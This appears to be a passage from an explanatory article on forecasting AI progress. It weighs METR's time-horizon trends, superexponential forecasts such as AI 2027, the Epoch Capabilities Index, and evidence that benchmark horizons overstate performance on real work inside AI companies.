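The three curves that keep rising reach the first milestone less than a year apart and the second two and a half years apart. These differences are modest for such enormous growth, but the fourth curve, which levels off, fits the same data and almost never reaches the milestones. Choosing between continued growth and a plateau therefore requires information beyond the graph.

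A commenter from METR replied to the post, objecting that the data go back to 2019 and that the more sharply bent curves would fit the early models badly. The author then repeated the analysis with all the models, and the curves still fitted about equally well.

The post also argued that METR overstated the length of task that models can do 80% of the time by roughly a factor of ten, because very hard tasks drag down the average. METR's defenders answered this point better, replying that its curve already reflects hard tasks because it uses the results of every task at each length. The author withdrew part of the explanation. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% figures about twice as high as METR's. Both sides agreed that the data are weak here, and the post estimates that the difference changes forecasts by at most about a year.

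### Superexponential forecasts

There is a theoretical argument for expecting the doubling time to keep shrinking. An AI that could do anything people can do, at any length, would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system is ever built, the horizon will have reached infinity in a finite time, which is impossible under exponential growth. A METR author calls this a good argument but warns that it is little help in predicting when this would happen. In a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing one assumption about how the doublings speed up moves the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

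The data don't help to choose that assumption. The Bayesian reanalysis also included a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, like the ones for population and world output. The estimated date hardly moved from the starting guess, so the past horizons contained almost no information about the date.

One superexponential forecast is old enough to check. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, forecast the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time. A commenter in the *tdko's Shortform* thread read its line as reaching four hours at the end of 2025, and doubted that any model would get there that year because GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes. The METR commenter under the Bayesian post gives about 42 minutes for what was probably Opus 4.5. By these figures, the line was nearly six times too high in the same year that the seven-month line was too low.

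Since then the case for acceleration has come from another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI builds it by combining many benchmarks into one score, without timing people on tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that this lets the index cover more kinds of test than METR does, but that its points don't correspond to anything outside the tests. A straight line on the index means steady improvement. It indicates exponential growth only if every gain of a given number of points corresponds to multiplying some other quantity by the same factor.

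In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes a little over four months.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is now speeding up its own development. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding is that Anthropic's models have gained on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Outsiders can't properly check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence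 METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Because of the finding, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work on the AI Futures forecasts, predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will replace human AI researchers in 2027. They calculate that the speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even so, the scenario's line for task length was wrong at the end of 2025. The finding is better evidence for superexponential growth than the shape of that line, because it identifies a cause. But it covers one year at one company, and the low end of its range is a speed-up of only 30%.

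### Benchmark tasks and real work

Other critics accept that models have improved quickly on METR's tasks but doubt that this is strong evidence about ordinary work. METR agrees that the results don't transfer directly. When it applied the method to other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. The trends in these fields were also exponential. If this gap stays proportionally the same and horizons double every 3.6 months, computer use would lag behind METR's original tasks by about 19 to 24 months.

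Tasks that a program can mark are also a special case because companies can use them for reinforcement learning, which gives models a great deal of practice at tasks like METR's. The METR author says that a benchmark of this kind will overestimate real performance unless it is more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, reports how AI agents performed on real work inside the company. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for customers. A 46% success rate on tasks of that length implies a time horizon of a little over two hours, far below the 12 hours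 that METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses these figures, and similar ones from Google, to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. Naam compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. For the same models, the length implied by benchmarks is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the implied length is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes.

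The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. Naam calculated the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from a direct measurement by METR, and it is well above the 16 hours beyond which METR called its own measurements unreliable. The comparison at 80% is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do, as Naam's critics have objected. If 15% of the tasks in a company were impossible as described, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

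Naam also claims that real-world task lengths are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend, so the gap is widening. Naam bases this on OpenAI's 80% figures from June to October. This second claim matters more to a forecaster, because a constant gap of 33 times would put real work about 18 months behind the benchmark at the present pace, whereas a widening gap would mean that the trend doesn't hold for real work at all.

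OpenAI's success rates on two-to-four-hour tasks, however, suggest growth at almost the same rate as METR's. They rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, the time horizon grew by a factor of about 3.6, doubling every 3.8 months. This calculation uses only two dates, and the tasks may have changed between them, since employees who trust a model more may give it harder work or get better at choosing work that suits it. The figures clearly show that benchmark horizons overstate what models can do in a company, but they don't yet show that progress there is slower.

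Models also do poorly on tests of judgement, though they have improved somewhat. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

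Ratings like these can't be turned into a doubling time, because they have no unit in which one result is twice another. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check. For now, the exponential trend is well supported for well-defined software tasks, and anyone who extends it to research or management assumes that progress there happens at the same rate.
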